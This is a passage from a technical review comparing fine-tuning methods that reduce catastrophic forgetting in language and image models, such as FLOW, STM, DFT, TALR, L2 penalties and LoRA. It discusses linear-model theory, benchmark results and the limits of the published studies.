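Prashant and colleagues use the result to justify smaller steps when the batch loss is high, but they say they have not shown the bound to be tight. Pinsker's inequality alone makes the bound loose for very easy and very hard tokens. When the target is a single correct token with probability *p*, the true difference is 2(1 − *p*).

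| Probability of the correct token | Loss | True difference | Pinsker's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.98 | 3.03 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 2.00 | 4.29 |

The limit is close to the true difference in the middle of the range. But as the probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the limit rises by more than 40% while the true difference barely grows. The square root of the loss therefore exaggerates how much more dangerous the hardest tokens are than moderately hard ones.

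### What the bound leaves open

The theorem gives only an upper limit on forgetting, so it doesn't prove that a high-loss batch causes forgetting. The first-order change in the old loss is −η times the dot product of the old-data and new-data gradients, and its sign depends on the angle between them. If the gradients point the same way, a step on hard new examples lowers the old loss. If they are perpendicular, the first-order change is zero however high the new loss is. The proof uses the worst case, where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and the old loss rises by η times the product of their lengths.

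In the linear model, the old loss is at its minimum at θ_old and its gradient is zero, so the first step on new data causes no first-order forgetting. In the uncorrelated case, the first step of standard fine-tuning raises the old error to 1 at a learning rate of 1/2 and to 0.25 at a learning rate of 1/4, so halving the learning rate cuts forgetting by a factor of four. A pretrained language model is not exactly at a minimum on its old data, but if it is close to one, the η² term may describe early forgetting better than the √𝓛_B term that motivates the schedule.

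The bound also gives no reason to prefer lowering the learning rate to down-weighting hard examples. Down-weighting a hard example shrinks its gradient, and lowering the learning rate shrinks the whole batch's step, so both lower the bound. Experiments on what the model learns would have to justify keeping hard examples at full weight.

Prashant and colleagues prove the result for plain gradient descent but run their experiments with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradient size, so shrinking all gradients by the same factor barely changes the steps. One of their control experiments suggests how much this weakens the link between the proof and the experiments. It varies the cap on gradient length, a common precaution called clipping. Under plain gradient descent, lowering the cap from 1 to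 0.01 would shorten steps by up to a hundred times. When they lowered it by this much with AdamW while teaching Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors, the average change on old benchmarks went only from −9.6 points to −8.3, and accuracy on the new facts fell from 83.5% to 81.8%. Caps low enough to cut forgetting substantially also seriously damaged learning.

### When one model can do both tasks

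In Sanyal and colleagues' linear model, no method, including replay, could bring the errors on both tasks to zero. The old and new inputs each vary in every direction, so θ_old is the only perfect solution to the old task and θ_new the only perfect solution to the new one. But networks with many more parameters than training examples can often fit both tasks, and then forgetting means that training failed to find a solution that exists.

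Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyse that situation in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*. Their linear model has more parameters than any one task determines, and at least one setting of the parameters fits all the tasks. Gradient descent runs to convergence on each task in turn, with no protection against forgetting. They show that each round of training moves the parameters to the nearest point that fits the current task. This is a projection onto that task's solutions, so it never increases the distance to a solution of all the tasks.

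In the earlier two-weight network, training on the new example moves the weights to (3, 1). The output on the old example is then 4 instead of 2, but the distance to (3, −1), the only weights that fit both examples, falls from 2.8 to 2. So a model can forget a task while getting closer to the weights that would solve every task. Training on the old example again moves the weights to (2, 0), and another round on the new one moves them to (3, 0), where the output on the old example is 3. Each further round halves the remaining error.

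How much the model forgets after seeing each task once depends on the angle between the tasks. With a single angle θ between them, the loss on the first task after training on the second is proportional to cos²θ·sin²θ, which is 0.03 at 10°, 0.25 at 45° and 0.03 at 80°. Tasks that are nearly identical or nearly unrelated therefore cause little forgetting, and partly overlapping tasks cause the most. The two-weight network's inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 0), are at the worst angle, 45°. Larger tasks have several such angles between them. Evron and colleagues prove that the model never forgets, whatever the labels, exactly when all of these angles are 0° or 90°. The base model's loss on a new example does not indicate the angle, because it depends only on the new label and the old parameters.

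Forgetting can be much worse over long sequences. If there are 100 tasks, each turned by 0.9° from the one before, each projection preserves almost all of the remaining distance to the joint solution. After the last task, the model is still 98.8% as far from the joint solution as it was after the first. By then it has turned through about 90°, and its error on the first task is close to the maximum. Evron and colleagues use a more elaborate sequence of this kind to prove that average forgetting over all tasks can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, even though one setting of the parameters would solve every task.

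Returning to old tasks prevents this. When tasks recur in a cycle or in random order, worst-case forgetting falls towards zero as training continues. Evron and colleagues proved an upper bound for random order that grows with the number of parameters, and *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) gives the first bound that does not. These guarantees help a company that still has its old data, but they do not cover a single round of fine-tuning on someone else's model.

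### The limits of staying close

Without the old data, a practitioner can still penalise distance from the base parameters. This works well when one solution fits every task and tasks recur in random order. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, prove that no method in their setting can guarantee a worst-case loss that falls faster than 1/*k* over *k* rounds. A fixed L2 penalty and a fixed limit on the number of steps per task each come within a logarithmic factor of that rate, and a penalty that increases from round to round achieves it.

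A single penalty strength can fail when the data are noisy. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, study two tasks that have the same ideal parameters but provide different information about them. They split the final error exactly into forgetting and intransigence, and a stronger penalty lowers forgetting but raises intransigence.

One of their examples has two parameters that matter. With *n* examples per task, the old inputs vary by 1 in the first direction and by only 1/*n*² in the second, and the new inputs vary by 1/*n* in both. The old data therefore give an accurate estimate of the first parameter but almost no information about the second, while the new data give a rough estimate of each.

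- The first parameter needs a strong penalty. Without one, the model replaces an accurate value with a noisy one, and the old task's error rises by an amount that doesn't shrink as *n* grows.
- The second parameter needs a weak penalty. With a strong one, the model keeps a value that is mostly noise, and the new task's error stays equally large.

No single penalty strength satisfies both requirements. Training on both datasets together would solve the problem, with error going to zero as *n* grows. In simulations with 200 parameters, Li, Wu and Braverman found that a well-chosen penalty did about as well as joint training when the two tasks were moderately different, but worse when they were very different. In the moderate case, some penalty strength reduced both kinds of error at once, so the dilemma was mild there and severe only for the most dissimilar pair.

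Limiting how long or how fast a model trains has much the same effect as a penalty. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, study a sequence of *T* tasks whose ideal parameters vary at random around a common average. They prove that gradient descent with a fixed number of steps per task and a well-chosen step size matches the best L2 penalty, up to a difference that shrinks as 1/*T*. The best step size shrinks roughly as ln *T*/*T*, so the best step size for 1,000 tasks is about 3% of the best for 10. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) shows that the best penalty likewise grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks, so with either method a model should learn less from each new task when it has more tasks to remember.

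Karpel and Soudry also prove that an equal penalty on all parameters fails in one setting, where the correct change involves only a few parameters and there are fewer examples than parameters. Learning new facts may resemble this case if a model stores each fact in a small part of the network, but the theorem covers only linear models. A separate penalty for each parameter can do better, and a full matrix of penalties, which also covers combinations of parameters, can in principle eliminate forgetting. For a model with a billion parameters, however, that matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries, and computing it requires the old data.

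## Benchmark comparisons on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In the linear model, FLOW protects the old task only by not fully learning the new one. In real networks, the resulting loss of accuracy depends on the task. Sanyal and colleagues, who developed FLOW, tested it on school mathematics and photographs. Prashant and colleagues compared it with their own method, FINCH, on three tasks that the base models do badly. FLOW lowered accuracy on the new task by about one point in mathematics, 21 points on one set of car photographs, and 6 to 7 points on invented biographies. On one of the two models in the second study, it also caused more forgetting than standard fine-tuning.

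### School mathematics

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 worked solutions that a language model generated from the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They measured learning on GSM8K's test questions, word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. To measure forgetting, they used MMLU, MBPP (a set of short Python exercises), and the average of six common-sense tests.

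GSM8K is familiar in the sense relevant to FLOW because both base models already solve about a quarter of its questions, and the solutions consist of ordinary English and simple arithmetic.

| Method | Gemma: GSM8K | Gemma: MMLU | Gemma: MBPP | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: MMLU | Llama: MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.5 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 26.0 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 63.4 | 45.6 | 16.8 | 67.0 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
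| FLOW | 62.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 51.9 | 36.0 |
| L2 penalty | 62.9 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 66.9 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
| LoRA | 60.4 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 63.8 | 51.0 | 34.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 53.3 | 50.1 | 25.6 | 57.0 | 53.3 | 34.6 |

On GSM8K, FLOW scores 0.8 points lower than standard fine-tuning with Gemma and 1.4 lower with Llama, so it keeps about 97% of standard fine-tuning's gain. It prevents most of the forgetting, especially in programming. The MBPP scores are all multiples of 0.2, which fits a test of 500 exercises. If the test has that many, Gemma solves 142 before fine-tuning, 84 after standard fine-tuning, and 134 after FLOW. On common-sense tasks, standard fine-tuning lowers scores by 2.2 points for Gemma and 3.8 for Llama, while FLOW stays within 0.4 points of both base models.

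The abstract of the FLOW paper reports 5.4% more accuracy for Gemma on the old benchmarks. This is the average of gains of 2.5 points on common sense, 3.7 on MMLU and 10.0 on the programming benchmark MBPP, which accounts for more than 60% of the total.

The L2 penalty performs close to FLOW, scoring slightly higher on GSM8K with both models and slightly lower on the old benchmarks. These gaps are small for tests of this size. A score near 63% on a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and FLOW's two-point lead over L2 on MBPP is ten exercises. The mathematics results show convincingly that both methods reduce forgetting compared with standard fine-tuning, but not which of the two is better.

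The comparisons also don't show how much of FLOW's benefit comes from its example weights. Sanyal and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method and kept the one with the best GSM8K score. This was 0.00001 on Gemma and 0.00002 on Llama for standard fine-tuning, and half that on each model for FLOW. AdamW largely cancels the effect of smaller example weights on step length, so FLOW's lower learning rate made its steps about half as long. Shorter steps and example weighting could each reduce forgetting.

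The L2 runs used the same lower learning rates as FLOW and recovered more than three quarters of its advantage over standard fine-tuning on every old benchmark. The lower rates may therefore explain a good part of the retention, although the L2 penalty must have contributed something. Running standard fine-tuning at the lower rates would help separate the two effects. The search included such runs, but only its best runs appear in the published comparison.

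Choosing the learning rate by GSM8K score also uses the final test for a choice that should be made on a separate validation set, which slightly inflates every method's score. This way of choosing doesn't account for forgetting, so it can give standard fine-tuning a rate that gains a fraction of a point on the new task but greatly lowers performance on the old ones.

In one case, FLOW's weighting came with a higher score on the new task, GSM8K. Adding it to LoRA on Gemma raised GSM8K accuracy from 60.4 to 61.5, MMLU from 44.3 to 47.7 and MBPP from 25.8 to 28.8. The GSM8K gain is too small to rely on, but there is no sign that the weighting reduced accuracy on that task. Adding FLOW to the L2 penalty lowered GSM8K by 0.8 points and raised the old benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

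### Photographs of dogs and cars

The image experiments fine-tune the same base models on different tasks, so they show better than the mathematics tests how the degree to which FLOW hinders learning a new task depends on the task's familiarity. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on six datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, Caltech101 contains everyday objects, and the other three contain flower species, dog breeds and car models. For each method, they tried six learning rates on every combination of model and dataset, making 72 runs per method.

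Linear probing trains only a new output layer, so its accuracy shows how well the base model's existing features already separate the new classes. This gives a rough measure of how familiar a dataset is. Each cell in the table lists the figure for ResNet-18 first and ResNet-50 second. The last column gives the share of the benefit of training the body that FLOW keeps, calculated as FLOW's accuracy gain over linear probing divided by standard fine-tuning's gain over linear probing.

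| Dataset | New layer only | Standard fine-tuning | FLOW | FLOW minus standard | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 43.2 / 42.0 | 87.9 / 89.9 | 67.2 / 74.6 | −20.7 / −15.4 | 54% / 68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 / 67.8 | 83.4 / 86.1 | 79.0 / 79.4 | −4.5 / −6.7 | 81% / 63% |
| Stanford Dogs | 78.5 / 85.8 | 80.5 / 89.3 | 86.2 / 91.2 | +5.7 / +1.9 | over 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 / 86.6 | 96.2 / 97.6 | 88.3 / 91.1 | −7.9 / −6.5 | 47% / 41% |
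| Flowers102 | 87.2 / 83.6 | 92.5 / 91.7 | 90.0 / 86.8 | −2.4 / −5.0 | 54% / 39% |
| Caltech101 | 91.2 / 93.5 | 94.0 / 96.0 | 93.1 / 94.5 | −1.0 / −1.6 | 66% / 39% |

FLOW lowers average accuracy across the datasets by 5.1 points with ResNet-18 and 5.5 with ResNet-50, but few individual datasets are close to these averages. The drop is largest on Stanford Cars, where the base model's features are least useful. Among the datasets where accuracy falls, the drop is smallest on Caltech101, where the base model's features are nearly sufficient.

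On every dataset except Dogs, FLOW keeps between 39% and 81% of the gain from training the body, and Cars falls within that range on both models. But the gain itself is much larger on Cars, at 45 points on ResNet-18 and 48 on ResNet-50, compared with about 3 on Caltech101, so losing a third or a half of it matters far more. This suggests a quick check before using FLOW on images. If a new output layer on the frozen features already scores close to what the user needs, the part of the gain that FLOW loses will matter little.

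The check is only a rough guide. Dogs and CIFAR-10 have similar scores when only a new layer is trained, yet FLOW gains on Dogs and loses 6.5 to 7.9 points on CIFAR-10. Across the five datasets other than Cars, that score is only weakly related to how much FLOW gains or loses.

Dogs is a special case because its photographs come from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include many breeds. The base model has already trained extensively on this kind of picture, and possibly on some of the same images. Standard fine-tuning can therefore damage features that were already good, and methods that stay close to the base model do better. WiSE-FT, which averages the old and new parameters, also beats standard fine-tuning on Dogs, with 82.5% on ResNet-18 and 92.5% on ResNet-50. When the base model already knows a task, staying close to it can raise accuracy on the new data as well as the old.

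FLOW's retention is most impressive on Cars, the dataset where it also loses the most accuracy on the new task. After standard fine-tuning on Cars, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 both classify only 0.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, when random guessing would get 0.1%. After FLOW, ResNet-18 still scores 65.7% and ResNet-50 scores 72.6%, compared with 69.8% and 79.0% before fine-tuning. That retention is worth losing 15 points on Cars for a user who needs both skills, but it has no value for one who only wants to recognise cars.

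The near-zero scores probably overstate how much standard fine-tuning erased, because the original output layer cannot read features that have merely changed form.

The other methods for limiting forgetting retain less ImageNet accuracy than FLOW. Across the six datasets, the L2 penalty keeps an average of 34.8% on ResNet-18 and 44.8% on ResNet-50, compared with FLOW's 65.2% and 76.1%. Target accuracy with the penalty is almost as high as with standard fine-tuning, so the penalty evidently did little. Sanyal and colleagues chose its strength by target accuracy on one dataset, which favours weak penalties. A stronger penalty might have come much closer to FLOW.

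They also report that averaging the FLOW model with the base model improves on ordinary WiSE-FT, raising ResNet-50's combined score for old and new tasks from 71.5 to 76.0. But the averaged ResNet-50 does worse than a new layer trained on the unchanged body, scoring 73.8% against 76.5% on the new tasks and 78.3% against 79.0% on ImageNet.

### Biographies, chemistry and Galician

Prashant and colleagues chose tasks in which many of the tokens that matter are hard for the base model. They used Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3-8B.

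- **Biographies.** The data are 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. All the authors appear in training, since nobody could deduce an invented life from other people's. The test puts 400 of the questions in new words and asks the model to pick the true answer from several.
- **Chemistry.** These are undergraduate multiple-choice questions, with worked solutions by the OpenAI model GPT-4o.
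- **Galician.** This is a set of everyday instructions and answers that GPT-5.2 translated from English. Another language model compares the fine-tuned model's answer with the base model's and judges only the quality of the Galician, not whether the answer is correct or useful. The base model scores 50% by definition.

For each method they tried six learning rates and two batch sizes, except that LoRA had its own list of rates. They trained for up to five passes through the data and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation questions from the new task. They then averaged the changes on four old benchmarks (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU and IFEval).

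Three of the compared methods act on individual tokens. Selective token masking (STM) ignores tokens whose loss is above a threshold, while dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) and token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) reduce the weight of tokens to which the current model assigns a low probability. Each cell in the table shows the score on the new task, followed in brackets by the average change on the old benchmarks.

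| Method | Biographies, Qwen | Biographies, Llama | Chemistry, Qwen | Chemistry, Llama | Galician, Qwen | Galician, Llama | Mean old-benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5 | 52.8 | 29.2 | 38.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5 (−9.6) | 83.3 (−9.0) | 62.5 (−10.9) | 55.8 (−9.6) | 89.0 (−14.3) | 97.0 (−8.5) | −10.3 |
| FLOW | 77.5 (−8.0) | 76.0 (−12.2) | 58.3 (−6.6) | 50.8 (−10.2) | 90.0 (−12.3) | 94.5 (−17.8) | −11.2 |
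| STM | 53.8 (+0.6) | 50.8 (−3.4) | 49.2 (+0.4) | 55.0 (−0.8) | 81.5 (−1.0) | 95.0 (−4.0) | −1.4 |
| DFT | 55.8 (−1.1) | 58.8 (−4.2) | 46.7 (−2.0) | 49.2 (−9.7) | 80.0 (+2.4) | 93.5 (−8.6) | −3.9 |
| TALR | 62.5 (−2.5) | 63.3 (−4.8) | 48.3 (+0.1) | 54.2 (−5.1) | 77.5 (−0.9) | 93.0 (−3.8) | −2.8 |
| L2 penalty | 83.5 (−5.4) | 82.8 (−6.4) | 57.5 (−11.0) | 60.8 (−9.3) | 92.0 (−18.6) | 97.0 (−8.7) | −9.9 |
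| LoRA | 82.3 (−7.4) | 82.0 (−5.3) | 51.7 (−2.1) | 53.3 (−2.1) | 90.5 (−13.4) | 97.0 (−6.1) | −6.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 (−15.7) | 80.8 (−20.2) | 56.7 (−11.0) | 55.8 (−4.5) | 85.5 (−15.1) | 96.0 (−9.1) | −12.6 |

The dilemma is sharpest on the biographies. The base model cannot know anything about invented authors, so its 53.5% comes from guessing, probably helped by wrong options that are easy to rule out. On Qwen, standard fine-tuning adds 30 points, FLOW 24, TALR 9, DFT 2.3 and STM 0.3. STM forgets nothing on average, but it also learns nothing measurable on this test. On Llama it ends two points below the base model.

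FLOW probably does much better than the token methods here because it weights whole answers rather than single tokens and adjusts its temperature to the difficulty of the dataset. STM uses a fixed threshold, which Prashant and colleagues set at a loss of 2.5. This excludes any token with a probability below about 8%, and in a made-up biography those tokens are largely the facts. They report that higher thresholds improved accuracy but increased forgetting to nearly the level of standard fine-tuning.

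On Qwen biographies, FLOW recovers only 1.6 of the 9.6 points that standard fine-tuning loses on the old benchmarks. It reduces the drop on MMLU from 19.6 points to 12.7 but increases the drop on IFEval from 9.4 to 13.7. The tradeoff is worse than in mathematics, where FLOW prevented most of the forgetting and gave up about one point on the new task, compared with six here.

### Results that break the pattern

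Holding back hard examples can reduce learning without reducing forgetting. On Llama, FLOW scores below standard fine-tuning on all three tasks and also forgets more on all three. The gap in forgetting is largest on Galician, where FLOW's average drop is 17.8 points, against 8.5 for standard fine-tuning. Over all six settings, FLOW's mean change on the old benchmarks is −11.2 points, slightly worse than the −10.3 of standard fine-tuning. On this evidence, FLOW does not dependably prevent forgetting when fine-tuning on unfamiliar tasks.

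Part of the gap comes from IFEval. On Llama biographies, FLOW loses 36.9 points on this benchmark and standard fine-tuning loses 21.7. Without IFEval, FLOW's average drop is slightly smaller, at 4.0 points compared with 4.8 for standard fine-tuning. On Galician, however, FLOW also loses 31.8 points on HellaSwag, so excluding IFEval would not put it ahead.

IFEval is the only one of the four benchmarks that asks for long written answers. After standard fine-tuning on the biographies, Qwen's average IFEval answer shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, and Prashant and colleagues suggest that some of the drop in its score reflects these shorter answers. Fine-tuning can change how a model writes without removing knowledge. A model trained on thousands of examples that give brief facts about authors will tend to fail an instruction to write at least 300 words.

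STM's chemistry result on Llama is an exception in the other direction. It scores 55.0, against 55.8 for standard fine-tuning, and nearly eliminates forgetting. On Qwen, STM scores 13.3 points below standard fine-tuning on the same task. One possible explanation is that many of the hard tokens in GPT-4o's solutions are matters of phrasing, so Llama could skip them and still learn the chemistry, but the experiment does not test this.

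The chemistry test also appears to have only 120 questions, since every chemistry score in the table is a whole number of 120ths. If so, STM's loss on Llama is a single question. The standard error of each score is about 4.5 points, so most of the differences between methods on Llama chemistry could be due to chance. STM's loss of 16 questions on Qwen is harder to attribute to chance.

The L2 penalty matches standard fine-tuning on the Qwen biographies at 83.5% and cuts the average drop from 9.6 points to 5.4. It does almost as well on the Llama biographies. A model can therefore gain 30 points on new facts without all the forgetting that standard fine-tuning causes. This advantage does not carry over to the other tasks. On Qwen chemistry, L2 is five points less accurate than standard fine-tuning and forgets as much, and on Qwen Galician it forgets more. LoRA is more consistent. It learns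 the biographies almost fully and forgets less than standard fine-tuning in all six settings, but it is 10.8 points less accurate on Qwen chemistry.

The Galician task separates the methods least. Every fine-tuned Llama model in the table scores between 93% and 97%, which leaves almost no room for a loss in learning to show. A model can also succeed on this task by writing fluent Galician that is wrong. On Qwen, FLOW scores 90.0%, one point above standard fine-tuning. This suggests that weighting whole answers need not prevent a model from picking up a language, though it does not show that the model learned the content of the hardest answers.

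### How tuning changes the verdict

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about WiSE-FT, although both average the base and fine-tuned parameters equally. In the mathematics tests, it loses about ten points on GSM8K but preserves nearly all the old abilities. On the biographies, it learns almost everything but forgets more than any other method. Its IFEval score falls by 37.8 points on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

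The tuning rule is probably the reason. Sanyal and colleagues list no separate learning rate for WiSE-FT, which suggests that they averaged the base model with their standard fine-tuned model. Prashant and colleagues instead searched for the settings that gave the best new-task score. Averaging halves the distance that fine-tuning moved the parameters, so this search favours a model that moved much further before averaging. Even after averaging, its parameters may be further from the base model than those of a standard fine-tuned model, which can do more harm.

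The same rule may explain some of FLOW's forgetting on Llama. A method that is slow to learn hard examples needs a higher learning rate or more passes through the data to reach its best score, and both tend to increase forgetting. In the linear model, FLOW forgets the old task completely if training lasts long enough. However, this effect would not explain why FLOW forgot less than standard fine-tuning on Qwen under the same rule.

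Tuning by target accuracy suits users who want the new skill and will accept whatever retention results. The ranking could differ for users who would accept a small loss on the new task to avoid a large one elsewhere. When Prashant and colleagues ran standard fine-tuning at a deliberately small learning rate, the model forgot less and learned less in all six settings. The learning rate alone can therefore greatly change how much a method learns and forgets, so a comparison using one configuration per method shows only one point on each method's trade-off.

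### Tests by teams with no stake in FLOW

Prashant and colleagues independently tested FLOW, as did Diao and colleagues, again on mathematics. Diao and colleagues trained on 19,000 problems with solutions by a much larger Qwen model, keeping only those with correct answers. Their target score averages GSM8K and two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary-school students. Their benchmarks for old tasks are MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to. Each result is the average of three runs.

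| Model | Method | Mathematics | Change on old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (base 68.3) | Standard fine-tuning | 69.4 | −4.6 |
| | FLOW | 69.2 | −2.0 |
| | DFT | 63.5 | −3.0 |
| | TALR | 64.4 | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base 43.8) | Standard fine-tuning | 66.5 | −3.2 |
| | FLOW | 65.4 | −2.4 |
| | DFT | 55.3 | −4.1 |
| | TALR | 59.5 | −4.9 |
| GLM4-9B (base 34.5) | Standard fine-tuning | 40.1 | −6.0 |
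| | FLOW | 40.4 | −5.2 |
| | DFT | 36.4 | −8.4 |
| | TALR | 40.0 | −5.1 |

On all three models, FLOW stays within about one point of standard fine-tuning and causes less forgetting. These results agree with the original mathematics results and extend them to a model with 32 billion parameters. The retention gains are more modest, however. FLOW prevents more than half of the forgetting on Qwen3-4B but only about a quarter on Qwen2.5-32B and an eighth on GLM4-9B.

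Qwen2.5-32B gives the most informative comparison because it gained the most from fine-tuning, 22.7 points with the standard method and 21.6 with FLOW. On Qwen3-4B, standard fine-tuning added barely one point, so there was little gain for any method to lose. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the three-test average by 1.1 points, as much as FLOW's largest shortfall against standard fine-tuning.

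DFT and TALR look worse in the results from Diao and colleagues than in the other outside test, where both forgot less than standard fine-tuning in almost every setting. Here, each forgets more than standard fine-tuning on two of the three models, and both usually learn less as well. Qwen3-4B appears in both studies, so the choice of base model does not explain the disagreement. The training data, the old benchmarks and the tuning all differ, and any of them could explain it.

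Diao and colleagues may have tested a different version of FLOW, since their appendix describes it as dynamic, whereas the original method fixes each weight before training. They also tested their own method, which best preserved performance on the old benchmarks. Each of the three teams reports the best overall balance for the method it invented. That need not mean bias, since teams naturally publish a method in settings where it works, but it makes a team's favourable results for a rival's method more trustworthy than its unfavourable ones. FLOW's good results in mathematics are therefore more trustworthy.

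### What a task score leaves out

Neither of the two main studies reports how much its results vary between repeated runs. Sanyal and colleagues used a single random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of training. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does give a spread with each score. It fine-tuned three models on programming problems and then tested them on old benchmarks including GSM8K, where the spread ran from ±0.3 to ±1.1 points. The 0.8 points that FLOW lost on Gemma is about that size, so a repeat could plausibly show no loss or twice as much. The ten points that FLOW saved on MBPP and the 15 to 21 that it lost on Stanford Cars are far outside that range.

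The same study shows that standard fine-tuning does not always harm a model's existing abilities. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on the programming problems in the standard way, its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 35.4 to 55.1, and its average on four old benchmarks rose from 52.6 to 53.9. In such a case, a method that holds back hard examples can only lower accuracy.

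More runs would not reveal which examples a method fails to learn, because both studies report accuracy over the whole task. FLOW's 0.8-point drop on GSM8K could mean that the model misses a few more questions of every kind or, equally, that it misses nearly all the questions of some rare, hard kind. In the earlier example, in which one training example in a hundred introduces a new drug, FLOW gives those examples a weight of 0.00005. If the test had the same mixture, a model that learned nothing about the drug would lose at most one point of overall accuracy. That would look like a small drop in a table of benchmark scores, but the training would have failed for a hospital that fine-tuned the model to teach it about the drug.

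## Experiments on single tokens

The methods in the benchmark comparisons differ in learning rate, training length and much else besides their treatment of hard examples. Experiments on single tokens come closest to isolating the effect of hardness. A researcher can leave a training text's hardest tokens out of the loss, keep everything else the same, and measure the change in learning and forgetting. The model still reads those tokens as context, but training no longer corrects its predictions of them. Comparing this with a run that leaves out the same number of random tokens shows whether hardness mattered. Weighting whole answers doesn't allow this test, because every token in an answer shares one weight.

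### FLOW applied token by token

Sanyal and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind with Gemma 2 2B and the mathematics data from their main tests. With one weight per answer, FLOW reached 62.6% on GSM8K. With one weight per token, it reached 23.7%, below the base model's 24.5%. That 0.8-point gap is noise on this test, so the model had in effect learned no mathematics, but training still lowered its MBPP score from 28.4% to 22.0%.

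The answer weights formed a bell curve, while most of the token weights were close to 0 or 1. The probable reason is that FLOW sets the temperature to the median loss. Average losses of whole answers lie fairly close together, but token losses range from thousandths to ten or more. If the median token has a probability of 0.98, the temperature is its loss, 0.02. A token with a probability of 0.9 then gets a weight of about 0.005, and one with a probability of 0.5 gets practically zero. The token version therefore gives almost no weight to tokens that the base model didn't already predict with near certainty.

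Sanyal and colleagues speculate that the tokens with weights near zero were rare in the original training data and essential for learning the new task. They did not restore the weights of particular tokens to see whether learning returned. Their result also can't identify which tokens mattered, because FLOW suppressed moderately hard tokens along with the hardest.

### One formula behind several methods

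For a single token, FLOW's weight exp(−ℓ/τ) equals *p* to the power 1/τ, and the three token methods in the 2026 comparison by Prashant and colleagues belong to the same family. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) presents selective token masking (STM), which replaces the smooth curve with a cut-off. STM runs the starting model over the new data once, then ignores every token above a set difficulty during training and gives the rest full weight.

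Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) weights each token by the power formula itself. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the formula in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* from the same entropy-penalised problem as FLOW's weights, but recompute each token's weight from the current model at every step. The temperature is the median of the average token losses in the batch, and a floor stops any weight from reaching zero.

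Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the current model gives it. That is the power formula at a temperature of 1. *PriFT* (2026) writes DFT, TALR and several later variants all as the standard loss times a token weight.

| Method | Source of the probability | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.001 |
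|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | current model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| TALR, τ = 0.5 | current model | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| TALR, τ = 0.1 | current model | 0.35 | 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| STM | base model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FLOW on tokens, τ = 0.02 | base model | 0.005 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The TALR rows leave out the floor, which would raise the smallest weights.

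STM's usual cut-off is a perplexity of 2.5. The perplexity of a single token is 1/*p*, so STM masks every token with a probability below 0.4, or a loss above 0.92. The formula for perplexity in the STM paper contains a misprint, but the experiments show that the cut-off is not a loss. Wu, Tam and colleagues also tried a cut-off of 1,000, which still masked 6% of the tokens. No token has a loss that high, but any token with a probability below 0.001 has a perplexity above 1,000.

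Prashant and colleagues treated the value 2.5 as a loss, so their version was milder than the original. The model still learned nothing measurable about the fictional authors.

### Fixed weights and moving weights

STM uses the base model to choose which tokens to mask and does not update that choice, so a masked token stays masked even if it later becomes easy for the model to predict. TALR and DFT recompute token weights during training, so a token gains influence as it becomes more probable.

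A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose a single score determines a token's probability *p*, and each step of plain gradient descent raises that score by 0.1 × weight × (1 − *p*). The table gives the approximate number of steps until *p* reaches 0.5.

| Weight on the token | Starting at *p* = 0.1 | Starting at *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard fine-tuning) | 31 | 79 |
| Current probability (DFT) | 133 | 10,100 |
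| Starting probability, kept fixed | 309 | 79,000 |
| 0 (masked) | never | never |

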